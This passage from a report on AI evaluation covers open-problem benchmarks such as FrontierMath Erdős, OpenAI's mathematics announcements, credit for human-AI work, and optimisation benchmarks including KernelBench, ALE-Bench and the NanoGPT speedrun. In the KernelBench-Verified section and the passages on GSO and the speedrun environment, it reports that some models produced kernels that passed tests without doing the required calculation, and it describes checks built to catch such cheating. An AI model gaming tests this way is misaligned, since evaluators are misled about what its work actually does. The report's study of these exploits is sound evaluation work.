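|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 in July 2026 | An object or algorithm | A separate program for each problem | Probably not |
| HorizonMath | 113, ten already solved | A formula or object | Programs, and a language model that looks for forbidden steps | Unknown |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | A Lean proof or disproof | Comparator | Yes, unless the axioms leave it undecided |
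| OEIS Open | 492 | A Lean proof or disproof | SafeVerify, with Comparator planned | Yes, with the same exception |
| First Proof | 10 per batch | A written proof | Two or three referees per submission in the second batch | Yes |

### How organisers choose the problems

Solving a problem that nobody cares about means little, so organisers ask experts to rate each problem's significance. Mathematicians propose the entries for Open Problems, and the editorial board assigns each to one of four levels. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines a problem at the lowest level, "moderately interesting", as one that is at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on. A "breakthrough" would interest the typical mathematician in any field. When two levels seem plausible, the board tends to choose the lower one.

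Contributors to the pilot also estimated how long the best-placed human expert would need for a 50% chance of success. The estimates ranged from one week to ten years, and contributors warned that they might be no better than noise. The estimate for M23 was three to twelve months, although mathematicians had known of the gap since the 1980s. The ratings of significance are probably more useful, since an expert can judge how important a result would be without knowing how to get it.

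For FrontierMath Erdős, one expert, Bloom, chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems on his website. He required that a human solution be worth a paper in a high-level journal, and he calls the choice personal and subjective. OEIS Open took much less work to build, but it is much harder to interpret. Google's Gemini model picked its conjectures from 2,649 in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, under instructions to find interesting ones that were not famous. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of them. For 47 percent, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, so many of these conjectures may be open only because few people have tried them.

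The chance that a solution exists matters most for sets that test objects. For the Open Problems pilot, Epoch wanted contributors to put that chance at 80 percent or more, though many who gave figures between 50 and 80 percent were very unsure. For the full set, it estimates that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems are unsolvable as stated, which would put the highest possible number of solutions between 30 and 45 out of 50. Daniel Litt, another member of the board, concludes that it will be impossible to know when the set is saturated.

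Organisers also try to keep problems independent, so that one idea does not count several times. Bloom avoided pairs in which solving one problem would immediately solve the other. But seven of his 68 problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. He thinks one insight could settle all seven, though that would surprise him, and it would raise a model's score by ten points. Three more conjectures come from asking how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Because Lean tasks require proving or disproving a statement, each value became its own conjecture, and a proof of any one would disprove the other two.

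### Problems that Epoch removed

Once a problem's solution is public, the problem no longer tests discovery, so Epoch retires it from Open Problems, whoever solved it. As a result, the set has no percentage score that could rank models. FrontierMath Erdős keeps solved problems, and Epoch can later filter out those solved before a model's training cutoff to make comparisons fair. Problems can expire quickly, as when other mathematicians solved two of those in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) while the paper was still being prepared.

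Epoch AI has also had to remove problems because they were badly chosen. Its change log lists five such removals between March and September 2026, for three reasons.

Epoch removed two problems in July because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a surface with many singular points, and Epoch had already found a method that the verifier could not handle. The other was to find an algorithm that determines whether a knot can be untied by letting the string pass through itself once. This problem was in the most ambitious part of the set, and the pilot announcement had used it as the example of a breakthrough. Epoch tests verifiers on variants with known solutions, but a new solution may take an unexpected form. Epoch removed a third problem in September because it was no longer confident that a solution small enough for the verifier existed.

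Epoch AI removed the other two problems because they were not significant enough. One was the first problem in the set that AI solved. It asked for hypergraphs, which are collections of points grouped into sets of any size, that avoid a certain pattern and are larger than the best known ones by a constant factor. Two people got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Will Brian, the mathematician who had contributed the problem, called it "exciting". In July, Epoch announced in *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* that the problem had not met the minimum standard of significance, whatever the merits of the solution. Epoch had removed the other problem in March, after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right.

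Epoch had described the set as essentially a "preregistration" of which problems were interesting, meant to stop people from playing down AI's successes afterwards. It removed two problems for lack of significance, both after AI had produced a solution. Epoch may well have been right about both, but solved problems get much more scrutiny than unsolved ones, so these corrections tend to remove more successes than failures. For the later 50 problems, Epoch has an editorial board and written definitions of each level, which should make such reversals rarer.

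### Unsolved questions outside mathematics

Other comparable sets are harder to check. *UQ* (2025) collects unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on many technical subjects. Some of the people who asked the questions helped verify the models' answers. They know what they meant to ask, but may not be able to judge a difficult answer. Wang and colleagues list ambiguous questions, fragile verification and the need for community involvement as limits on the set's reliability. A forum question may also be unanswered because few people read it, so being unsolved is weaker evidence of difficulty than it is for a conjecture that experts have worked on.

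FrontierCS, which covers algorithms and other parts of computer science, avoids the problem of judging answers by having a program score each attempt from 0 to 100. It has more than 100 tasks for which nobody knows the best possible solution. The tasks are closer to contests for the best result than to open questions. Neither set covers the laboratory sciences, where confirming a new answer often takes an experiment.

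## Running models on unsolved problems and counting solutions

One way to measure AI progress is to count the open problems that models have solved, provided the solutions can be checked, but most of the solutions people cite come from company announcements. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased version of Astra, each of which resolved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. OpenAI calls them "a selection" in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, and that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success. Brown did not say how many, and the $2,000 excludes the cost of the failed attempts.

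### What announcements leave out

This evidence has other gaps besides unreported failures. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes that people often don't disclose the costs, how much a human mathematician guided the model, or how much the earlier literature had already covered. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems.

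Counting failures can make models look much less capable than their successes alone suggest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tracked AI attempts at Erdős problems. In January 2026, when individual successes were getting wide attention, the success rate was put at one to two percent, and most of the successes were on easier problems.

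In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, a claim that was later withdrawn. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Finding published solutions is useful, but it is a different skill from solving open problems.

A fixed list of problems and a fixed budget fill most of these gaps, because the organisers give all models the same problems, record every failure and its cost, and keep people out of the process. Prior literature remains a problem, since a model can solve an open problem by recombining known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom regard this as legitimate research, though it makes the novelty of a solution hard to judge.

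### The September 2026 run

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. The models had no human help, but they could run code, delegate work to subagents and consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures in 68 attempts, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 per attempt, Astra's solutions cost about $10,000 each.

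One of the problems Astra solved, Erdős problem 126, is about adding any n different whole numbers in pairs and counting the primes that divide at least one of the sums. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in the 1930s that this count must grow at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

The other solution, to problem 74, concerns infinite networks in which, after a few links are deleted, any n points can be coloured with two colours so that no linked points share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of deleted links grows with n. Astra showed that three colours always suffice if that number grows slowly enough.

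Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different versions of the harness, which raised the number of conjectures it had solved at least once to five.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
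| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. Spending more found more solutions, but each solution cost much more. The total of five is not a benchmark score, because the other four models got no extra attempts.

The cost of a successful attempt also understates the cost of finding a solution, because it leaves out the failed attempts. Astra's proof of problem 548 cost $363, but it took three attempts to get one. *h1* (2026), which tests a system for proving theorems, likewise reports cost only for attempts that succeeded. It gave three models between 9 and 16 attempts each at six Erdős problems, capped at $300 per attempt. Repeated attempts show how reliably a model solves a particular problem, whereas one attempt at each of 68 problems shows how many different problems it can solve.

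### Correcting the price afterwards

OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so the harness calculated Astra's costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Astra's prices were about twice as high, so attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572.

Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts, without rerunning the test, and accepted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the actual prices. This removed one success, the disproof of problem 1, which had cost $405. The failures needed no correction, since an attempt that failed with $560 would presumably also have failed with $300.

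The correction isn't perfect, because Astra could see a budget tool that showed about $160 spent and $140 left when it had really spent $300. If the tool had shown that the money was nearly gone, Astra might have started writing up its proof sooner or abandoned an unpromising approach. The wrong figures could have raised or lowered its score.

Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000 using Sol's prices, which matches 68 attempts at $300 each. At Astra's actual prices, their figures for individual attempts add up to about $37,000. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for the ten August results also uses Sol's prices, so by the same ratio it would be nearly $4,000.

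Because the budget is in dollars, a model may score higher if its developer halves its prices, since it can then do twice as much work for $300. The benchmark therefore measures what a model can solve for a given amount of money, which is useful to know but is not the same as ability.

### Luck and reliability

Two solutions against none is weak evidence that Astra is the better model. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven. If Astra and Sol are equally capable, the two successes were equally likely to fall on any two of their 136 attempts. The chance that both fall on Astra's attempts is 68/136 × 67/135, or about 0.25. The chance that both fall on Sol's is the same, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.5. If Sol still solved none, Astra would have needed six solutions to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

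Including the other models doesn't settle the matter, because if two successes fell at random among all 340 attempts, the same model would get both about 20 percent of the time. The four models that scored zero can't be ranked against one another.

Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, and each of these solutions cost less than $300. With 95 percent confidence, its success rate is above 61 percent on problem 74 and above 47 percent on problem 126. In a first examination, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. Every solution to the other three problems cost at least $300, so a second run under the original rules would probably score two again.

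These results are compatible. Fisher's test on the scores treats the 68 conjectures as a sample, and there are too few successes to predict which model would do better on a similar list. The repeated attempts show that Astra can reliably solve two particular conjectures.

They also make it likely that the other models are worse at problem 74. Astra solved it in all five attempts, not counting the benchmark attempt that drew attention to the problem, while the four other models each failed their only attempt. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.008 for this difference, but it treats the four models as one group. A single failure is too little evidence to show that any one of them is worse than Astra.

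Astra's failures were also consistent. Adamczewski and Bloom had it make two to five complete attempts at each of 56 other conjectures, and all 172 failed. Its average chance of solving one of these in a single attempt was therefore probably below 2 percent. OpenAI showed a month later that these failures did not mean the problems were out of reach for AI.

### OpenAI's October proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and had expanded these tests after its existing mathematics benchmarks saturated. The release included solutions to many of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures.

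This time OpenAI gave the number of problems it had tried. Dividing the 372 families by the 4,000 problems gives 9 percent, but that is not a success rate, because a family may contain several results and some families report progress on a problem instead of a solution. OpenAI may also have left out some successes, since it published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

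The compute figure has the same weakness as the one from August. OpenAI said the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, but that average covers only the published results and leaves out thousands of unsuccessful attempts.

OpenAI had asked a group of independent mathematicians how to release the work. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the group's recommendations included publishing prompts and computing costs, but that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, advised treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

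The day after releasing the proofs, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version at that point, so the number of valid solutions could still fall as mathematicians read the rest.

The October release is much better evidence than the August one because it includes hundreds of results and a rough denominator. But it can't be used to calculate a FrontierMath Erdős score for the new model, because that would require knowing how many attempts the model made at each of the 68 conjectures and what each attempt cost.

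### The list after publication

AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, according to the solutions list for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. These include the five that Astra solved for Epoch. Epoch updates the list by hand, and a copy from 23 November still showed 17, so the true number may be higher.

These solutions had not contaminated any scores by the end of October, because they all came after June 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models Epoch had tested. If Epoch later filters out all 17 to keep comparisons fair, 51 conjectures will remain.

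That filter would distort comparisons with older models, much as MathArena's Apex set does. Astra would score zero on the remaining 51 problems by construction, so a new model that solved two of them would look better than Astra, even if it would do no better on the original 68. The smaller list can still show that the new model solved a problem nobody had solved before.

Solved conjectures can still help compare models if they are kept in the evaluation. Epoch AI points out that if a later model fails on a conjecture that an earlier one solved, the later model is probably weaker. Possible contamination strengthens this evidence, because the later model was more likely to have seen a proof. Success on a solved conjecture may only mean that the model memorized a proof.

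Solutions can also make other problems easier. Quanta Magazine reports that within days of one AI solution to an Erdős problem in 2026, people used related techniques to solve other important problems. A model trained after such a solution is published has an advantage over older models, even on conjectures that are still open. Excluding the solved conjectures does not remove this advantage.

### Humans, AI and credit

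The models in the FrontierMath Erdős run worked alone, so any solution was clearly theirs. FrontierMath: Open Problems also accepts outside solutions, which people and AI may have produced together. Epoch's own runs give a model four attempts per problem, each limited to one million output tokens, and a mathematician must confirm a solution before Epoch adds it to the total.

At first, Epoch AI credited a joint solution to AI only if the AI had worked completely autonomously, and otherwise credited humans. On 11 August 2026 it applied this rule to the polynomial for the group M23, which Huang and colleagues had found using AI. One of them said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning, and another wrote that some of the most important decisions were clearly human judgements. Epoch marked the problem as solved by humans because it credits AI only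 when AI unambiguously supplied the core ideas.

The next day Epoch made the opposite decision about the problem of finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three humans and Claude. Epoch provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, and said it would revise this if the team reported that humans had contributed significantly to the core mathematical ideas.

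Both solutions came from people working with AI, but they were credited differently largely because the teams described their work differently. Such descriptions are a weak basis for measurement, since a mathematician may prefer to stress the human contribution, while an AI company's employee has a reason to stress the model's.

In September Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. It advises anyone who must classify each solution as either human or AI to count these as AI solutions. The original rule counted solutions with human involvement as human, so the change can raise the number of AI solutions even if no more problems are solved. The new label describes joint work more accurately, and joint work is becoming common. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25 percent of mathematics preprints in August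 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution.

### Being first to solve a problem

Epoch AI describes early AI solutions as an "existence proof" that AI can make significant contributions to research mathematics. For that purpose, it doesn't matter how many attempts failed, provided the solution is correct and came from the AI. Failed attempts do matter when ranking models, because the first model to solve a problem may just be the first that anyone tried on it with enough effort.

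Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, ran Claude Fable 5 on the ten problems from OpenAI's August results, and thezvi reports that it had solved five within a day. Alpöge said the model worked autonomously from a generic prompt, without internet access. Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had not used a control group. Fable 5 was already available when OpenAI announced the results, so at least half of them did not require a new model.

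The ten problems were on the list because Astra had solved them, so Astra was bound to score ten out of ten, and the result does not show that it is twice as good as Fable 5 at such problems. The list left out the problems that Astra failed, some of which Fable 5 might have solved. Alpöge also had an advantage over OpenAI, because he knew that a model had already solved every problem on the list. A month later Fable 5 solved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, where it had to write its proofs in Lean and could spend at most $300 on each.

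Open Problems has a fixed list, but its record of solutions has a similar weakness. Anyone can try the problems as often as they like and report only their successes. OpenAI, the only organisation that has bought access to the verifiers, can also check candidate solutions privately. In June 2026 Epoch stopped showing failed AI attempts on its website, so if a model has no solution listed there, readers can't tell whether it failed many times or nobody tried it.

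The best-known claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is not on these lists. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that it "fell" on 20 November to Alpöge, working with internal Claude models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites a more cautious *Scientific American* headline, in which he claims to have proved it. If the proof is correct, it will be far more important than any score in this section, but it won't show how much of the work was Claude's, how many attempts failed, or whether another company's model could have done the same.

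## Scoring improvements on the best known result

Optimisation tasks give partial credit, unlike open conjectures, where a model that comes close to settling one gets the same zero as a model that makes no progress. Any valid solution gets a score, and a faster program, a shorter delivery route or a tighter bound gets a better one. Evaluators don't need to know the best possible solution, because they can compare each new solution with the best one found so far.

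### Building an optimisation task

A program must be able to compute the objective. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes choosing problems that leave ample room for new ideas but already have established baselines and measures.

AlgoTune tests whether models can speed up existing code. Epoch AI describes 154 tasks, including compressing files and encrypting data, each with a reference solution from a widely used software library. Within a fixed budget, the model edits its program, times it and checks its output against held-out tests. The harness keeps the fastest valid version. The score for a task is the reference's running time divided by the new program's, so a program that takes half as long as the reference scores 2.

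Correctness and speed need separate checks, since a program that returns wrong answers can be very fast. Computers round numbers, so the checks usually accept small errors, but if the permitted error is too large, a program can gain speed by calculating less precisely. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a rerun of some of the hardest tasks in KernelBench, another test of code speed, with the permitted error cut from 0.01 to 0.0001. Programs were timed over 128 runs instead of 10, and earlier record-holding programs were run on the same type of chip as the new ones, because speeds measured on different machines are not comparable.

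Five well-known examples follow the same steps:

| Evaluation | Objective | Reference | Check that a solution is valid | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune | Running time on 154 tasks | Solvers from standard libraries | Held-out tests | Harmonic mean of speed-ups |
| KernelBench | Running time on 250 tasks for graphics chips | PyTorch, a machine-learning library | Comparison of outputs, within a tolerance | Share of programs above a chosen speed-up |
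| ALE-Bench | Points in 40 contest problems | Human contestants | The contest's scoring program | Mean of a score based on rank |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model | The current record | The trained model reaches a set accuracy | None: a single task |
| AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems | Size or quality of a construction | Best published construction | A program for each problem | Share of problems improved |

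### Averaging speed-ups

The choice of average can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A matches the reference on two tasks and is 100 times as fast on a third, while model B is twice as fast as the reference on all three. Model A ranks first by the arithmetic mean of the speedups (34 against 2), but model B ranks first by the harmonic mean (2 against about 1.5).

| Model | Speed-ups | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
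|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 100 | 34 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The harmonic mean, which AlgoTune uses, measures how much time the model saves overall if the reference takes equally long on every task. If each of the three tasks takes the reference 100 seconds, the total is 300 seconds. Model A takes 201 seconds and model B takes 150, so B is better for someone who has to run all three.

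The geometric mean is higher for A, but its ranking does not depend on the reference. If someone finds a reference solution for the third task that is ten times as fast, the speed-ups become 1, 1 and 10 for A, and 2, 2 and 0.2 for B. A's harmonic mean is now 1.4 and B's is 0.5, so their order has reversed even though neither model's programs have changed. The geometric means fall to 2.2 and 0.93, but A's is still 2.3 times B's.

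*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) originally scored a model by the share of its programs that were correct and beat the reference by more than an adjustable factor, rather than by averaging their improvements. Evaluators can raise the factor when scores get too high. However, a program that barely passes the threshold counts as much as one that far exceeds it.

Wrong answers also complicate an average. If it includes only the tasks a model solved correctly, each model's average covers a different set of tasks. In a 2026 rerun of KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had an average speed-up of 0.53 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.46. But Opus 4.8 solved only 75 percent of the tasks correctly, against 95 percent for Opus 4.7, so it may have looked faster because its failures removed tasks on which it would have been slow.

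### When the reference is too slow

In KernelBench, models write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that progress on the benchmark translates directly into faster kernels in practice, but this is true only if the reference is as fast as what people already use.

PyTorch has a one-line setting that runs matrix multiplications on a faster part of the chip, with slightly less precision. The original benchmark left it off. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned it on, which made the reference more than 1.5 times as fast on 24 percent of the tasks. It also retested every kernel on inputs three times as large, one hundredth as large, or reversed in sign.

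The average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. None of the seven models averaged a speed-up above 1 at any difficulty level. On tasks that chain several operations, the faster reference caused nearly all of GPT-5.5's drop, lowering its average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. The extra inputs mattered more on single operations, where they cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the reference changed.

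The extra inputs exposed kernels that passed the original test without doing the required calculation. One such kernel had a reported speed-up of 374. If a model merely matched the reference on 99 other tasks, that one false result would raise its arithmetic mean to 4.7, its geometric mean to 1.06 and its harmonic mean to 1.01. The harmonic mean limits the effect of an undetected exploit, but it also gives little credit for a real breakthrough on one task.

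Evaluators can also penalise the exploits they detect. The leaderboard of GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up software, has a second score that does this. GSO's detector compares the model's changes with the human solution and the test cases. Both this kind of check and a list of extra inputs can miss exploits that their designers did not foresee.

A legitimate speed-up can still make something worse that the objective leaves out. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28 percent needed more memory than PyTorch, and the original benchmark did not measure memory use.

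The 0.88 figure comes from a test in which models could not run or revise their code. It is an average over tasks that counts only the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each, so it does not show how often a single attempt would be slower. Agents that can time their programs and try again might well do better.

### Human contestants as the reference

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs heuristic contests, whose problems have no known exact solution. In one, a program plans a route that picks up and delivers parcels, and a shorter route scores better. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turns 40 past problems into a benchmark and includes scripts that set up rented servers to match the contest's machines. A model can test its program on public inputs as often as time allows, but its final score comes from hidden inputs. AtCoder uses a similar safeguard in live contests.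 According to its *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the final tests exclude every input used for the provisional ranking.

Scores on different problems have different units, so ALE-Bench converts each one into a "performance", typically between 0 and 3500, based on the rank the program would have had among the human contestants. The overall score is the plain average of these performances.

Among models with little chance to revise their programs, o3 did best in 2025, with an average performance of 1,044, compared with 1,260 for the average human. With four hours to revise, o4-mini averaged 1,520, which put it in the top 22 percent of people. AtCoder's own rating system would have put it in the top 12 percent, because that system rewards high results without penalising low ones. People with ratings similar to o4-mini's reached a performance of 1,600 on 56 percent of problems, while o4-mini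 did so on 32.5 percent. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend using average performance rather than the rating for AI systems.

The harness affected scores more than most differences between models did. On a subset of ten problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1,167 with a basic version of ALE-Agent, a harness built for these contests, and 1,879 when the harness also supplied expert advice and searched more widely for solutions. The cost rose from about $8 to $100 per problem.

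ALE-Agent has since entered live contests, and Sakana AI, which built it, reports that it beat all 804 human contestants in a four-hour contest in December 2025, at a cost of about $1,300. Its results across contests were less consistent, and its rating would have put it 66th among active users. In July 2026 an OpenAI system won the heuristic division of AtCoder's annual finals, where an OpenAI model had come second in 2025. The 2025 winner, Przemysław Dębiak, guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the system's score (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026).

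Imajuku and colleagues argue that ALE-Bench can keep measuring progress after AI passes the best people, since the true optima are out of reach. This is true of the raw scores, but the performance metric depends only on rank, so a system gets the same performance whether it beats every contestant narrowly or by a wide margin. If models win every contest, this metric will saturate and evaluators will need to compare raw scores.

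A score that records only whether a program is acceptable saturates much sooner. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* reduces the results of each of 102 models to accepted or not. By that measure, o4-mini scores 98 percent, slightly ahead of the much newer GPT-5.5 at 97.5 percent.

### Records become harder to beat

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must predict unseen text to a fixed accuracy (a cross-entropy loss of 3.28). *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* states that models in the main track may use at most 124 million active parameters.

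Training in the NanoGPT speedrun took 45 minutes in May 2024. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record was about three minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). In May, djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reported a submission at 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds. The latest figure, 77.34 seconds, comes from a June social-media post listed in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026). The post credits Recursive SI's "AI-for-AI" work with cutting the record from 79.7 seconds.

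The record training time fell 15-fold in the first eight months and 2.3-fold in the next 17. A one percent improvement in 2026 may therefore be a greater achievement than a much larger improvement in 2024. One early record cut training time by about 30 percent, mainly by adopting a newly released software feature. METR classified the records by the depth of the ideas behind them and found that shallow and moderate ideas together accounted for about 21-fold of the total 31-fold speed-up.

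AI systems have made small gains on late records. *Aster* (2026) reports cutting the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds (1.6 percent) and lists gains of 1.3 and 0.9 percent for two earlier AI systems. METR rated all four records credited to AI by April 2026 as shallow or moderate. It cautioned that recent human records were similar and that four records were too few to show that AI's ideas are shallower than people's. One of the AI systems found that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months.

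The leaderboard shows only attempts that worked. METR points out that a person shared the credit for every AI record, and that nobody disclosed the number of failures or the computing used. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives more detail about effort. Two agents, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked for two weeks on a related track that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimiser, the method that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Their roughly 10,000 runs used about 14,000 chip-hours. Opus reached 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

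Each published record is the next entrant's starting point, so much of a new record comes from earlier work. This also happens with contest problems. On one 2024 AtCoder problem about drawing a polygon, ALE-Agent's solution would have placed fifth, and another AI system, ShinkaEvolve, improved it enough to place second. By November 2026, an agent in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) scored above the human winner, but it could have benefited from two years of published solutions. Imajuku and colleagues found no sign of contamination in 2025, but they tested much older models.

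### The best possible score is usually unknown

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies the same approach to mathematics. A language model proposes changes to a program that searches for a mathematical object, and an evaluator runs the program and scores the result. The system keeps the best programs in a database and picks the next ones to change from there. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75 percent of more than 50 problems and improved on it in about 20 percent.

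One problem was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central sphere of the same size, so that all of them touch it and none overlap. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593. A program can check the arrangement by measuring the distances between the spheres. Mathematicians had proved only that the number can't exceed 868, so nobody knew how close 593 was to the maximum.

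Another problem was to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles 4-by-4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that also works for complex numbers. Nobody knows the minimum for 4-by-4 matrices, but mathematicians have proved that seven is the minimum for 2-by-2 matrices, so no future model can improve on that result.

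Averaging the percentage gains would be nearly meaningless here, since the extra sphere is a gain of 0.2 percent and the saved multiplication a gain of 2 percent. Reporting the share of problems improved avoids comparing the sizes of these gains. But that share depends on which problems DeepMind chose, because a record that few people have tried to beat is easier to improve than one that many have worked on.

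Running times have a minimum too, since a program has to read its input and a training run has to process some text. Evaluators rarely know that minimum. If the fastest possible NanoGPT run took 70 seconds, the June record could improve by only about 10 percent. When a record stops falling, it is therefore unclear whether the models have stopped improving or have reached the limit, as with Brier scores.

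### Whether the improvement should be the aim

In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) argue that evaluators worry too much about ranking models. Most benchmarks award points for problems that people have already solved, so a higher score adds nothing to knowledge. They propose benchmarks whose objective is a scientific goal, so that a new best score advances the field. They still consider comparing models useful for diagnosis, but not the goal of evaluation.

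One example is a test environment based on the NanoGPT speedrun. An AI system may change almost any part of the training program, but the environment imposes its own training data, test data and accuracy calculation when the program runs. It also prevents changes that would give the model access to text it should not have. These checks block some ways to cheat, but they also rule out real innovations in the accuracy calculation.

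In a run of about 900 programs with OpenAI's o3, the environment produced one that trained the model in 172.68 seconds, compared with the record of 175.2 seconds at the time. Jin and colleagues then gave three newer models 50 rounds each. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 173.28 seconds but often produced programs that failed. GPT-5 reached 174.48 seconds and Gemini 2.5 Pro 174.78. The researchers thought GPT-5 might do better with more rounds.

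Someone who wants faster training can use an improvement whichever model found it, but a 1.5-second gap from one search per model is very weak evidence for choosing between models. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up whole applications, found that one run per task was not enough to rank agents whose scores were a few points apart. Its second version leaves out the single-run results from the first, including GPT-6 Astra's.

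Results from different dates are even harder to compare, because improving on a record of 77 seconds is much harder than improving on one of 175. METR suggests starting agents from a chosen point in the speedrun's history and comparing their progress with what people achieved from there. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* has 19 tasks of this kind, each starting from the training program of an earlier record. Every model gets the same starting point, but the later records are public, so a model may have seen the improvement it is supposed to find. Jin and colleagues object that such tests measure the ability to reproduce results rather than discover them.

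The case for *Progress over Points* also depends on improvements being useful outside the benchmark. The best example is Muon, an optimiser from the speedrun that developers later used to train the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR warns that other tricks may not work at a larger scale, since the speedrun's model has 124 million parameters and leading models may have more than 100 billion. KernelBench gives stronger reason for caution, because many of its apparent speed-ups disappeared when the reference used a setting already available to everyone.

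## Scoring agents by money earned or goods produced

Some evaluations put an agent in charge of a shop, a factory or a trading account and score it by the money or goods it has at the end. Most of the decisions are easy on their own, but the task is difficult because their effects last. *AutoVend* (2026) observes that a seller's decisions change its stock and cash long afterwards.

### Vending-Bench

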